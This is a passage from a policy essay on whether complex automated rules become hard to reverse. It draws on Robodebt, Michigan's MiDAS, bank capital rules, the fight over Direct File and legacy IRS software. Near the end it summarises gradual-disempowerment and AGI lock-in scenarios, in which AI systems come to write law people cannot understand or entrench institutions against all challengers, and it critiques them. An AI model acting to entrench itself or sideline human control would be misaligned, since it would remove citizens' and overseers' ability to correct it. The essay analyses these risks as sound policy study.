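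Explaining individual results helps the people who receive those results much more than it helps lawmakers or specialists. Even an adviser that explained every result perfectly would not replace statistics on how the rules treat different groups, or researchers who know which groups to compare.

The thought experiment also assumes that nobody needs to check the adviser. Real models still make mistakes on legal questions, and people who cannot follow the law are unlikely to catch them. The reply that an AI can explain any bill therefore works best while some people can still understand the bill themselves.

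### When the explanation differs from the law

The IRS already explains complicated law to millions of people in simpler words, through publications, web pages and automated assistants. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied what happens when this guidance departs from the law. In their account, the people who draft tax statutes do not intend most of the public to understand the statutes, and rely on the IRS and private advisers to explain them. One former drafter said it hadn't seemed to matter much what the tax code looked like to a lay person.

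Suppose an official web page tells self-employed people that they can never deduct the cost of a certain kind of training, although the statute allows it in some cases. A hairdresser who trusts the page pays too much tax. Someone whose lawyer reads the statute claims the deduction and, if the claim is reasonable, will probably avoid a penalty even if it is rejected.

If the page is too generous instead, the hairdresser claims a deduction that the law does not allow. The IRS can reject it in an audit because the page does not bind the agency. Blank and Osofsky say in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022) that taxpayers who rely on such guidance have almost no protection against penalties. People without expert advisers can therefore lose money whether the explanation is too strict or too generous.

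Simplified explanations also spread to training materials for tax professionals and to widely used tax software, according to University of Miami's *Simplexity* (2016), an article on the same research. A taxpayer who checks the IRS's page against a commercial program may therefore find the same mistake in both. A language model trained on those pages could repeat it too.

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to use language the public can understand, but it leaves the complicated law in force. If legislators also rely on AI explanations, they will be voting on the explanation as much as on the bill. Blank and Osofsky suggest that guidance should warn readers about conflicting law and link to it. They also consider changing the penalty rules for people who relied on the guidance. This would give officials a stronger reason to make the guidance accurate, because the government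 would bear some of the cost of an error.

### Foreseeing what an amendment will do

Lawmakers already depend on computer models to predict the effects of tax bills. In 2001 Congress did not understand the tax code as a whole, but the Joint Committee on Taxation could still warn it that the alternative minimum tax would apply to more taxpayers.

Better tools could extend that foresight. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, examines what would happen if governments translated tax law into a formal language that computers can process. Doing this while drafting a bill could let the legislature make many of the decisions about its meaning that it now leaves to agencies and courts. But Lawsky warns that formalization could make tax shelters easier to develop, even for people with little tax expertise, and could make the law more complex.

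Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek (2022) describe a similar race in tax law. They explore how AI could search for loopholes so that Congress or the Treasury could close them. If large accounting or law firms build the technology first, the government could lose a great deal of money without noticing.

Lawmakers need to foresee loopholes at least as well as the people who want to exploit them. A legislature could require a search for loopholes before the final vote and publish the results. It would still have to guess how people will react to a new rule, because translating the statute into code can't show that.

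### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in welfare benefits. Many owed nothing. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

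Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of what they had paid over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided the reported pay evenly among the fortnights in that period. Suppose a shop assistant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. If her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, averaging put her income at A$1,000 every fortnight. The system then treated this as unreported income for the fortnights she was on benefits and claimed back some of those benefits.

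The department had long compared benefit records with tax data, but it used mismatches only to choose about 20,000 cases a year for staff to investigate. Staff would contact the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, mostly online. If people did not explain a mismatch, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system averaged their income and could raise a debt. They had to disprove the debt with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

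*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Australian Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number of victims as more than 500,000.

Complexity was not the main cause, because averaging is simple arithmetic and specialists saw the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

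People outside the department noticed the error too. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. It did not agree to cancel the debts based on averaging until 2020.

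The institutions that should have acted on this knowledge failed to do so. The commission criticized the ombudsman, the administrative tribunal and other watchdogs for not hindering the scheme. It also called removing people from the process "a key factor in the harm," according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It described the software as "extremely rigid," according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

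Complexity did make it harder for recipients to defend themselves. Many confirmed a correct annual figure without knowing that the system would average it. A benefit based on annual income would have been easier to check against tax records, but it would not have helped people in the fortnights when they had no money. The rule therefore had to assess income by fortnight, but the department ignored that requirement because actual fortnightly income was expensive to verify.

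The commission makes recommendations for all three groups. People affected by an automated decision should get a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review. Independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms, and a public body should audit them. Cabinet ministers should see the legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

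Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake between 2013 and 2015 with MiDAS, a system that searched the agency's records for fraud. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could record fraud and impose a heavy penalty without any staff reviewing the case. In a later review, the agency found that most of these fully automated decisions were wrong.

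Fraud requires deceiving the agency on purpose, and silence does not show intent. Any caseworker would have understood the rule, so complexity again explains much less than the decision to let software accuse people without a check. Reviewing a few hundred cases by hand before launch would probably have exposed the error rate.

### Bank capital rules

Complexity is a much better explanation in banking. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, and regulators require a minimum amount of it. The simplest measure is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets. Regulators have relied more on a risk-weighted ratio, which gives safe assets less weight.

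Suppose a bank has $12 of capital and owns $100 each of government bonds, mortgages and loans to companies. Its leverage ratio is 12 divided by 300, or 4 percent. If the bonds count for nothing, the mortgages for half their value and the company loans in full, its risk-weighted assets are $150 and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 percent.

In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England described how these rules had grown. The first international agreement, Basel I (1988), was 30 pages long, and banks could work out their ratios with pen and paper. Regulators began to let banks use their own risk models in 1996, and Basel II extended this to ordinary lending in 2004. Basel II had 347 pages and Basel III had 616. The number of calculations for a large bank had risen from a handful to several million.

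If the bank in the example adopts a model that counts its mortgages at 15 percent of their value, its risk-weighted assets fall to $115. Its ratio rises from 8 to 10.4 percent, although its capital and loans are the same. An investor who wants to know whether 15 percent is reasonable must judge the model, which may depend on thousands of estimates based on only 20 or 30 years of data.

Haldane and Madouros tested which measure better predicted bank failures in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Their first sample contained about 100 banks with assets over $100 billion, and they counted a bank as failed if it needed government intervention or went through a formal process for failing banks. Their second sample contained 8,500 US banks, most of them small.

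| | Large international banks | US banks, mostly small |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | about 100 | 8,500 |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Did the leverage ratio predict failure? | Yes | No clear link |
| Did the risk-weighted ratio predict failure? | No clear link | Yes |

Among the large banks, those that failed had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the others. The complicated measure did worst at the banks with the most complicated assets, where in theory it should have been most useful.

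Small banks showed the opposite result, so it is hard to conclude that simple rules are always better. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets whose risk only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Alternatively, detailed risk weights may work well when risks are easy to estimate.

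Missing checks also contributed to the problem in banking. Regulators let banks supply their own risk estimates, and designed Basel II so that using internal models would usually lower the capital a bank needed. But unlike the averaging in Robodebt, these calculations were so complicated that outsiders could hardly compare one bank with another, a check they could have made if the calculations had been simpler.

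Checking also became a much larger job. British banks filled in returns with about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011.

Basel III kept the risk-weighted ratio and added a minimum leverage ratio as a backstop. Someone who cannot follow a bank's models can still divide its capital by its assets, and a large gap between the two ratios is a reason to ask questions. Other complicated systems could use a crude second measure in the same way, as long as people do not start to manipulate it too.

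### Rules that people cannot follow

People in all these cases could have understood the rules with enough time and access. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026), a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers a future in which people could not understand the rules. He asks what would happen if AI systems that generally outperform people began to write, interpret and enforce law. Several of the dangers he describes match King Rex's failures.

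- AI systems could change rules so fast that nobody knows what the law is at a given moment.
- They could write judicial opinions that rest on reasoning people cannot understand.
- They could set standards that people cannot meet, such as a duty to guard against an enormous number of risks.
- They could adjust rules in real time, so that the rules were no longer general or public. Kolt thinks that this would be arbitrary power and not law.

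If everyone has good tools, standards that people cannot meet without help may be the least serious danger. A driver needs a speedometer to obey a speed limit exactly, but everybody understands what the limit means and can argue that it is too low. Rules that only a machine can apply could be equally acceptable if people understood their purpose and could measure the result. Tools would not help if the rules themselves made no sense to people, as with a speed limit that changed every second for reasons nobody could explain.

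Kolt also gives a reason to doubt the reply that AI can explain the law. Only a few companies make leading models, so the AI that drafts a statute and the AI that interprets it in court may have the same flaws. The AI that explains the statute to voters could have them too, and its explanation would then be poor protection against an error in the draft.

Enforcement by AI could also make mistakes harder to correct. People can now break a bad rule and challenge it in court, partly because officials do not catch every violation. Kolt fears that systems able to detect and punish every violation would penalize people before they could challenge the rule.

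He does not claim to be certain of any of this, and he notes that AI might make law more consistent and so strengthen it. He warns about what could happen if governments hand over the writing of law, but they could still keep people in charge of the final text.

### Rules that update themselves

Some laws that change automatically would not need superintelligence. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) discusses rules that contain a learning algorithm. Its examples include an anti-money-laundering tool that protects banks from liability if they use it, a vaccine allocation that changes as a disease spreads, and a pollution limit that responds to how companies behave.

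Suppose a legislature sets a goal for factory pollution, perhaps to reduce illness as much as possible without closing more than a few plants, and an algorithm adjusts the pollution limit every month to meet that goal. The algorithm's designers must decide how many closures a given reduction in illness is worth. Cuéllar and Huq see this as an advantage, because ordinary statutes often leave such choices vague and a written formula would let the public debate them.

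The algorithm can still go wrong in ways that people cannot see from the formula. If it measures pollution by readings from fixed monitoring stations, factories may release more at places or times that the stations miss. The readings improve, the algorithm relaxes the limit, and the air gets worse. Cuéllar and Huq call this "drift" and say that people may have to step in to correct it. Doctors who see more patients with asthma might notice the problem before the programmers do.

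Cuéllar and Huq do not think everyone needs to understand the algorithm in the same detail. They say that, at a minimum, agency officials and the companies that must obey the rule should understand certain things about how it performs, and affected people should be able to argue about its performance in terms the public understands. They also suggest building in a translation of the current standard into ordinary language and auditing the rule regularly for bias. A rule that failed an audit would lose its legal force.

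A factory manager deciding whether to buy a filter that will last 20 years needs to know how far the limit could move, as well as having a translation of this month's limit. The legislature could tell her by setting upper and lower bounds that only another vote could change, though this would make the rule less flexible.

Cuéllar and Huq also warn that a law that keeps adapting to new conditions could let a majority that lost power long ago go on pursuing its goals without anyone voting for them again. Ordinary laws go out of date, which forces later legislatures to reconsider them. They propose "tripwires" against abuses such as excessive coercion or capture by private interests. A legislature could add a simple tripwire for drift. If the pollution limit moved by more than 10 percent in a year, the algorithm would stop changing it until officials had held a hearing. Anyone could check whether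 the limit had moved that far, even if nobody could explain the change.

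## Whether complex automated rules could become impossible to undo

Stopping an algorithm from adjusting a pollution limit helps only if officials can then replace it. The argument's last premise is that complex automated rules become very hard to reverse, even though a legislature can repeal them with a vote.

Suppose voters in the city with the parking app elect a council that wants one price for every street. If drivers are paying the new price a month later, the old tariff was a case of ordinary persistence, meaning it had survived only because nobody with the power to change it had cared enough to do so. If the switch succeeds but takes three years, a new contract for the app and compensation for residents who bought cars with the discount in mind, it is a costly reversal. If one council after another has the votes, attempts the switch and fails, the tariff is locked in.

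A rule's age is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. Better evidence comes from cases where people who want a rule gone gain the power to remove it. A bad rule that lawmakers still like isn't locked in, and neither is one they eventually abolish at great expense.

### Firms that sell relief from complexity

Intuit sells TurboTax to people who find filing difficult, so it could lose customers if the government made filing easy. *Mr. Smith Gets an Education* (Bankman, 2019) reproduces an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that Intuit had fought for two decades against government plans for free filing software and pre-filled returns. When the Bush administration proposed free online filing in 2002, Intuit organized a group of software companies that offered it to 60 percent of taxpayers. In return, the IRS promised not to build a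 competing service.

A smaller company soon opened its free version to everyone, and 5 million people used the program in 2005. The IRS then agreed to restrict eligibility, and by 2019 the number of users had fallen to 2.8 million. Lobbying was one obstacle to a government service, but the IRS commissioner in 2002 also opposed one because he doubted that Congress would ever pay for enough staff to answer users' questions.

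The IRS's promise not to compete came close to lock-in because it bound the agency regardless of what taxpayers wanted. But the IRS dropped the promise in December 2019, after ProPublica's reporting caused an outcry.

California's ReadyReturn followed a similar course. In 2005 the state's tax agency offered pre-filled returns to about 50,000 people with simple finances, and about 11,000 used them. Intuit lobbied against the program, and the legislature let the pilot lapse. The company also spent $1 million supporting a candidate for state controller, an official who sits on the tax agency's board. His opponent, who favored ReadyReturn, won, and the agency brought the program back. Few of the people who qualified used it, and the state later merged it into another free filing service.

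The IRS opened Direct File in 12 states in 2024 and in 25 the following year. The Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) announced that the IRS would suspend the program, citing low use and a cost of at least $41 million, or $138 per return. But few eligible people use any of the free filing programs. The table combines the Treasury's figures with an estimate of how many people were eligible for Direct File from the department's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2026).

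| Free program, tax year 2024 | Eligible | Returns filed | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Counseling for the Elderly | 22 million | 1.2 million | 5.5% |
| Free File (commercial software) | 98 million | 2.7 million | 2.8% |
| Volunteer Income Tax Assistance | 67 million | 1.6 million | 2.4% |
| Direct File | 32 million | 0.3 million | 0.9% |

Direct File was in its second year, while Free File had been running for more than 20. The cost per return would also have fallen as more people used the program, because much of the work of building tax software is the same however many people use it.

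It is hard to say how much the tax preparation industry contributed to Direct File's end. Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, reports that its two largest firms spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year, and that the official who ordered the shutdown had met industry representatives beforehand. He contrasts Direct File with the Biden administration's improvements to online passport renewal and student aid applications, which no powerful industry opposed and the Trump administration kept.

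But Republicans had opposed Direct File from the start. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025), Intuit spent about $3 million on lobbying of all kinds in the first nine months of 2025, only slightly more than the year before. The change of government therefore probably mattered more than any increase in spending.

A future government could bring Direct File back. Smith and Zucker, who worked on the project, think it could relaunch within weeks because the code is public and well documented (*Reviving Direct File*, 2026). The IRS's *Direct File* code was still online in November 2026. A relaunch would probably take longer than that, because most of the original team has left and new staff would have to add the deductions that Congress created in 2025, but it would still be possible. Smith and Zucker also explain that the program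 was easy to end because it had not existed long enough for many people to defend it.

None of these fights was about the tax code itself. Direct File would have hidden complicated law from taxpayers much as TurboTax does, and Reason's *Simplify the Tax Code Instead of Creating an IRS Rival to TurboTax* argued that Congress should simplify the law instead of creating a government service. Intuit has defended its market for tax software, but that doesn't show it can stop Congress from repealing a phase-out. Its indirect effect on the law may be larger, because an IRS that doesn't fill in people's returns has less reason of its own to push for simple law.

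Intuit may also come to depend less on complexity. Its new Credit Karma Tax service files federal returns free and doesn't charge more for complicated ones, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*. Intuit presents the service as part of a broader financial service, so it may care more about attracting customers than about how complicated their returns are. But taxpayers who pay nothing extra for a complicated return have one less reason to object to complicated law.

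### Provisions and the people who benefit from them

Every tax break gives somebody a reason to defend it. If a country has ten equally large groups of taxpayers, and each group has its own tax break worth $1,000 per person, everybody pays $1,000 more in general tax to fund the breaks. If parliament then repeals one break and returns the money to all taxpayers, each person in that group loses $1,000 and gets back $100, while everyone else gains $100. The people who lose $900 will oppose the repeal much harder than the others will support it.

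If parliament repeals all ten breaks together, everyone loses $1,000 and gets $1,000 back. The only gain in this simple example is that nobody has to deal with the breaks anymore. If that work took $60 worth of each person's time, everyone would be $60 better off. Software that halves the work also halves the gain, to $30. Here absorption does make simplification harder, because it shrinks the one benefit all the groups share.

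Some tax breaks are even harder to repeal. If mortgage interest is deductible, buyers can pay more for a house, so prices rise. A family that buys at the higher price has paid for the deduction in advance, so it may be no better off, but it would still lose money if the government repealed the deduction. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975. Simple provisions can cause it as easily as complicated ones.

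The Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows that Congress can overcome such resistance by making many changes together. It cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and replaced more than a dozen tax brackets with two main ones. To pay for the lower rates, it ended a large tax credit for business investment and deductions for state sales taxes and consumer loan interest. Lobbyists fought hard for their clients' breaks, but the final bill passed the Senate 74 to 23.

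The reform fell far short of complete simplification. It kept the mortgage deduction and added complicated rules to stop people from using paper losses to avoid tax. Congress never adopted Ronald Reagan's 1985 proposal that more than half of Americans should not have to fill in a return. By 1990 it was adding a third tax bracket and two new phase-outs. Congress can therefore undo complexity and then restore it within a few years.

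In 1986 most people still did their taxes without software, so that year's reform can't show what happens once software is widespread. The 2017 tax law, passed when most people did use software, is better evidence. It nearly doubled the standard deduction, and the share of taxpayers who itemized fell from about 30 percent to about 10 percent. It also cut back the alternative minimum tax.

India's goods and services tax is a stronger test, because businesses file it through a national computer network. On September 3, 2025, the council that sets the tax decided to replace its four main rates with two, plus a higher rate for luxuries and harmful goods. The change took effect for most goods on September 22, so sellers had less than three weeks to reprice their stock and update their billing software. Software may have made this reversal easier, since a business that calculates tax automatically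 can switch to a simpler rule without retraining everyone who uses the software.

### Old programs as the working version of the law

A program that has applied a law for decades contains decisions that nobody recorded anywhere else. Suppose a statute requires interest on late refunds to run "from the due date," but a programmer in 1968 started the count on the following day. A team that replaces the program will probably test the new one by comparing its results with the old ones, so the new program will also omit that day of interest. If the team follows the statute, millions of refunds will change, and someone will have to decide whether the government owes the missing interest on past refunds.

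The IRS's Individual Master File, its authoritative record of individual tax accounts, dates from the 1960s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Information Technology* that the file's software uses "an archaic language requiring specialized skills." The IRS had been trying to replace the system for well over a decade when it moved staff from two essential parts of the project to other work, leaving its 2030 target for the replacement in doubt.

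The IRS later postponed its switch to a new processing engine until after the 2025 filing season, a delay that could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The agency put the engine into production in 2025. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that much work remains, partly because the master file connects to hundreds of other programs.

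Replacing the IRS's master file software is difficult and very expensive, but the agency is making progress. Even so, Congress has kept changing the tax law that the software applies. Since the 1960s, it has changed tax rates, created credits and repealed deductions, and programmers have updated the master file each time.

Old software sometimes limits what lawmakers can enact. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many states' unemployment systems were too old to calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress chose a simpler rule that gave every recipient an extra $600 a week. Some workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

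AI may make such systems cheaper to replace. IRS leaders want to use it to translate the old code into modern languages and aim to finish most of the modernization within two years. One employee told Government Executive that managers were pushing AI on the staff although "they don't have the right tools for us yet." The agency also lost 31 percent of its IT workers in 2025, so fewer people remain who can check the translations.

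The tools are improving quickly, though. Han and colleagues found that GPT-6 can already write a program that completes fairly simple federal returns without errors. A direct translation of the master file would keep the 1968 programmer's mistake, but a model could also compare each function with the statute and list the differences. People would then have to choose between the program and the law for each difference, which would be slow but possible as long as they can still read both.

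### Skills that nobody practices

People may also lose the ability to apply a rule once software does it for them. IEEE Spectrum warned that taxpayers who depend on tax software might no longer know enough about taxes to check its results. That is an opinion, and good studies of lost tax skills are hard to find, but there is better evidence from medicine. A 2025 study in Poland looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the introduction and 22 percent afterward. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else could explain part of the drop.

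A taxpayer who forgets how to fill in a worksheet can relearn it from the instructions. The loss of knowledge is more serious among the specialists who would write those instructions, or the staff who would keep an agency running during a change of system. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its chief executive now wants an "AI-first IRS." In its budget request, the agency says it must modernize its technology to maintain its performance with fewer employees.

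The IRS is therefore becoming dependent on automation before all of it works. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025 and found gaps in the skills needed to manage them. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The agency can still hire, and took on more than 4,000 people in 2026. But new employees need experienced ones to train them, so reversing the automation gets harder each year that the agency is short of either.

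### When institutions stop needing people

The mechanisms described so far leave people in charge, even if change is expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control altogether without any AI system seizing power. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they cannot ignore people's needs for long.

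If AI does that work instead, the state depends less on its citizens. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their people. An automated police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the government's ability to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and that people might eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs.

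Kulveit and colleagues write that if AI systems draft and interpret most legislation, they could favor rules that suit machines, until the law becomes "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans." Politicians might still vote, but they would ask AI systems what to enact, how to word it and what the existing law means. If the officials who review those answers also need AI to understand them, a legislature would have no independent way to find out what undoing a rule would do.

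Complex rules could contribute to several steps in this process, but each step needs something more.

| Step | What complex rules contribute | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Governments rely on AI to write and apply law | Staff cannot manage the rules without it | AI is cheap and good enough to do the work |
| Voters lose influence over the law | They cannot tell what a rule does or whom to blame | Statistics, experts and opposition parties fail to inform them |
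| Governments stop needing people | Nothing | AI produces most of the revenue and replaces police and soldiers |
| Businesses and culture do not push back | Very little | People lose their economic and cultural influence too |
| The change becomes permanent | Repeal is expensive and its effects are hard to predict | Nobody who wants to reverse it has the means |

The argument depends mostly on the step where governments stop needing people, which could happen even under a one-page tax code. That step is also doubtful. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. As long as elections decide who governs, a government may still need its citizens' votes even if it no longer needs their taxes.

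*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account. It points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. For law, that would mean decades in which scandals like Robodebt never led voters to demand change. The Australian government did cancel Robodebt's debts, though only after years of harm.

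Another account of permanent institutions relies even less on complexity. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI system could keep exact copies of itself and consult them whenever people disputed what a goal meant. The institution would also need enough power to defeat any challenger, but it could enforce simple rules as easily as complex ones.

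Complex rules are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for permanent disempowerment. They could make it more likely by giving governments a reason to hand work to AI and by making it harder for people to see what they have lost. People can still read the rules, and AI is helping them find laws to repeal.

### What happened to the complexity analyses

Congress tried to guard against complexity in 1998 by requiring yearly IRS reports and Joint Committee analyses of major bills. Blank and Osofsky (2022) found in *Simplicity Lost* that the IRS filed reports in 2000 and 2002, one more than Zelenak had counted, and then stopped. Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, wrote in 2014 that the two reports had led Congress to adopt many of their main recommendations.

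The Joint Committee kept analyzing bills, but often too late or too vaguely to matter. In June 2004 it said that a large business tax bill needed no analysis because none of its provisions applied widely, and the House passed the bill the next day. In October, after both chambers had passed versions of the bill, the committee warned that one deduction would affect "more than 10 percent of small businesses," an estimate that didn't distinguish between just over a tenth of them and all of them. It added that Canada had repealed a similar provision after many disputes. In 2017 it said that a new deduction for business owners would need no regulatory guidance, but the government soon had to issue a great deal of it.

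Blank and Osofsky mainly blame Congress, which provided too little money for the work, imposed no penalty when the reports stopped and rushed the 2017 law through. An IRS division used to comment routinely on draft bills, but it no longer exists. Blank and Osofsky propose that the IRS write its own report on each complicated bill, early enough for Congress to make changes. This would give lawmakers better information, but a majority that wants to pass a bill could still ignore a warning or waive a rule that Congress made for itself.

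### Safeguards that do more than warn

Lawmakers must act to keep a rule that has an expiry date, so a rule with no supporters should disappear. Idaho's reviews work this way. But federal tax law shows how this can fail. Congress wrote the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to expire after 2010, extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. It did much the same in 2025 with the individual tax cuts of 2017. Letting a whole package of tax cuts expire at once raises taxes on most households, so lawmakers renew the bad provisions with the good ones. Expiry dates work better if each provision needs its own vote, and they suit reporting duties better than they suit tax cuts that millions of people count on.

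A limit on the total number of rules makes agencies choose between old and new ones, as British Columbia's count did. Virginia's figures show that the results depend heavily on what a government counts. A legislature could instead limit the work that the rules require. Each year, trained staff could apply the rules by hand to the same 50 invented households. If the average time rose above a fixed limit, lawmakers would have to simplify some rules before adding more. Drafters could not meet that limit by deleting duplicate words, but they might write rules that were easy to apply to those 50 households and hard to apply to others. Replacing some of the households each year would make that harder to do.

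Fallback procedures let people keep a service running when its software fails. After a cyberattack shut down the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper. Care was slower and many patients lost appointments, but doctors still knew how to treat people. A benefits office could not work out thousands of complicated payments by hand, so it would need a simpler emergency rule, such as paying every household what it received last month and correcting the amounts later. Regular practice would reveal whether staff had lost the skills to do this before the office had to depend on them. A legislature using an automatability trigger could make this practice a condition for keeping the automated rule in force.

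Independent checking tools help only if they do not share the main system's errors. Direct File's public code is a good starting point, because a university or a newspaper could update it and compare its results with TurboTax's. To settle disagreements between the programs, the government would also need to keep paying people who can work out a return from the statute. A legislature would need the same people if it decided to replace the whole system.
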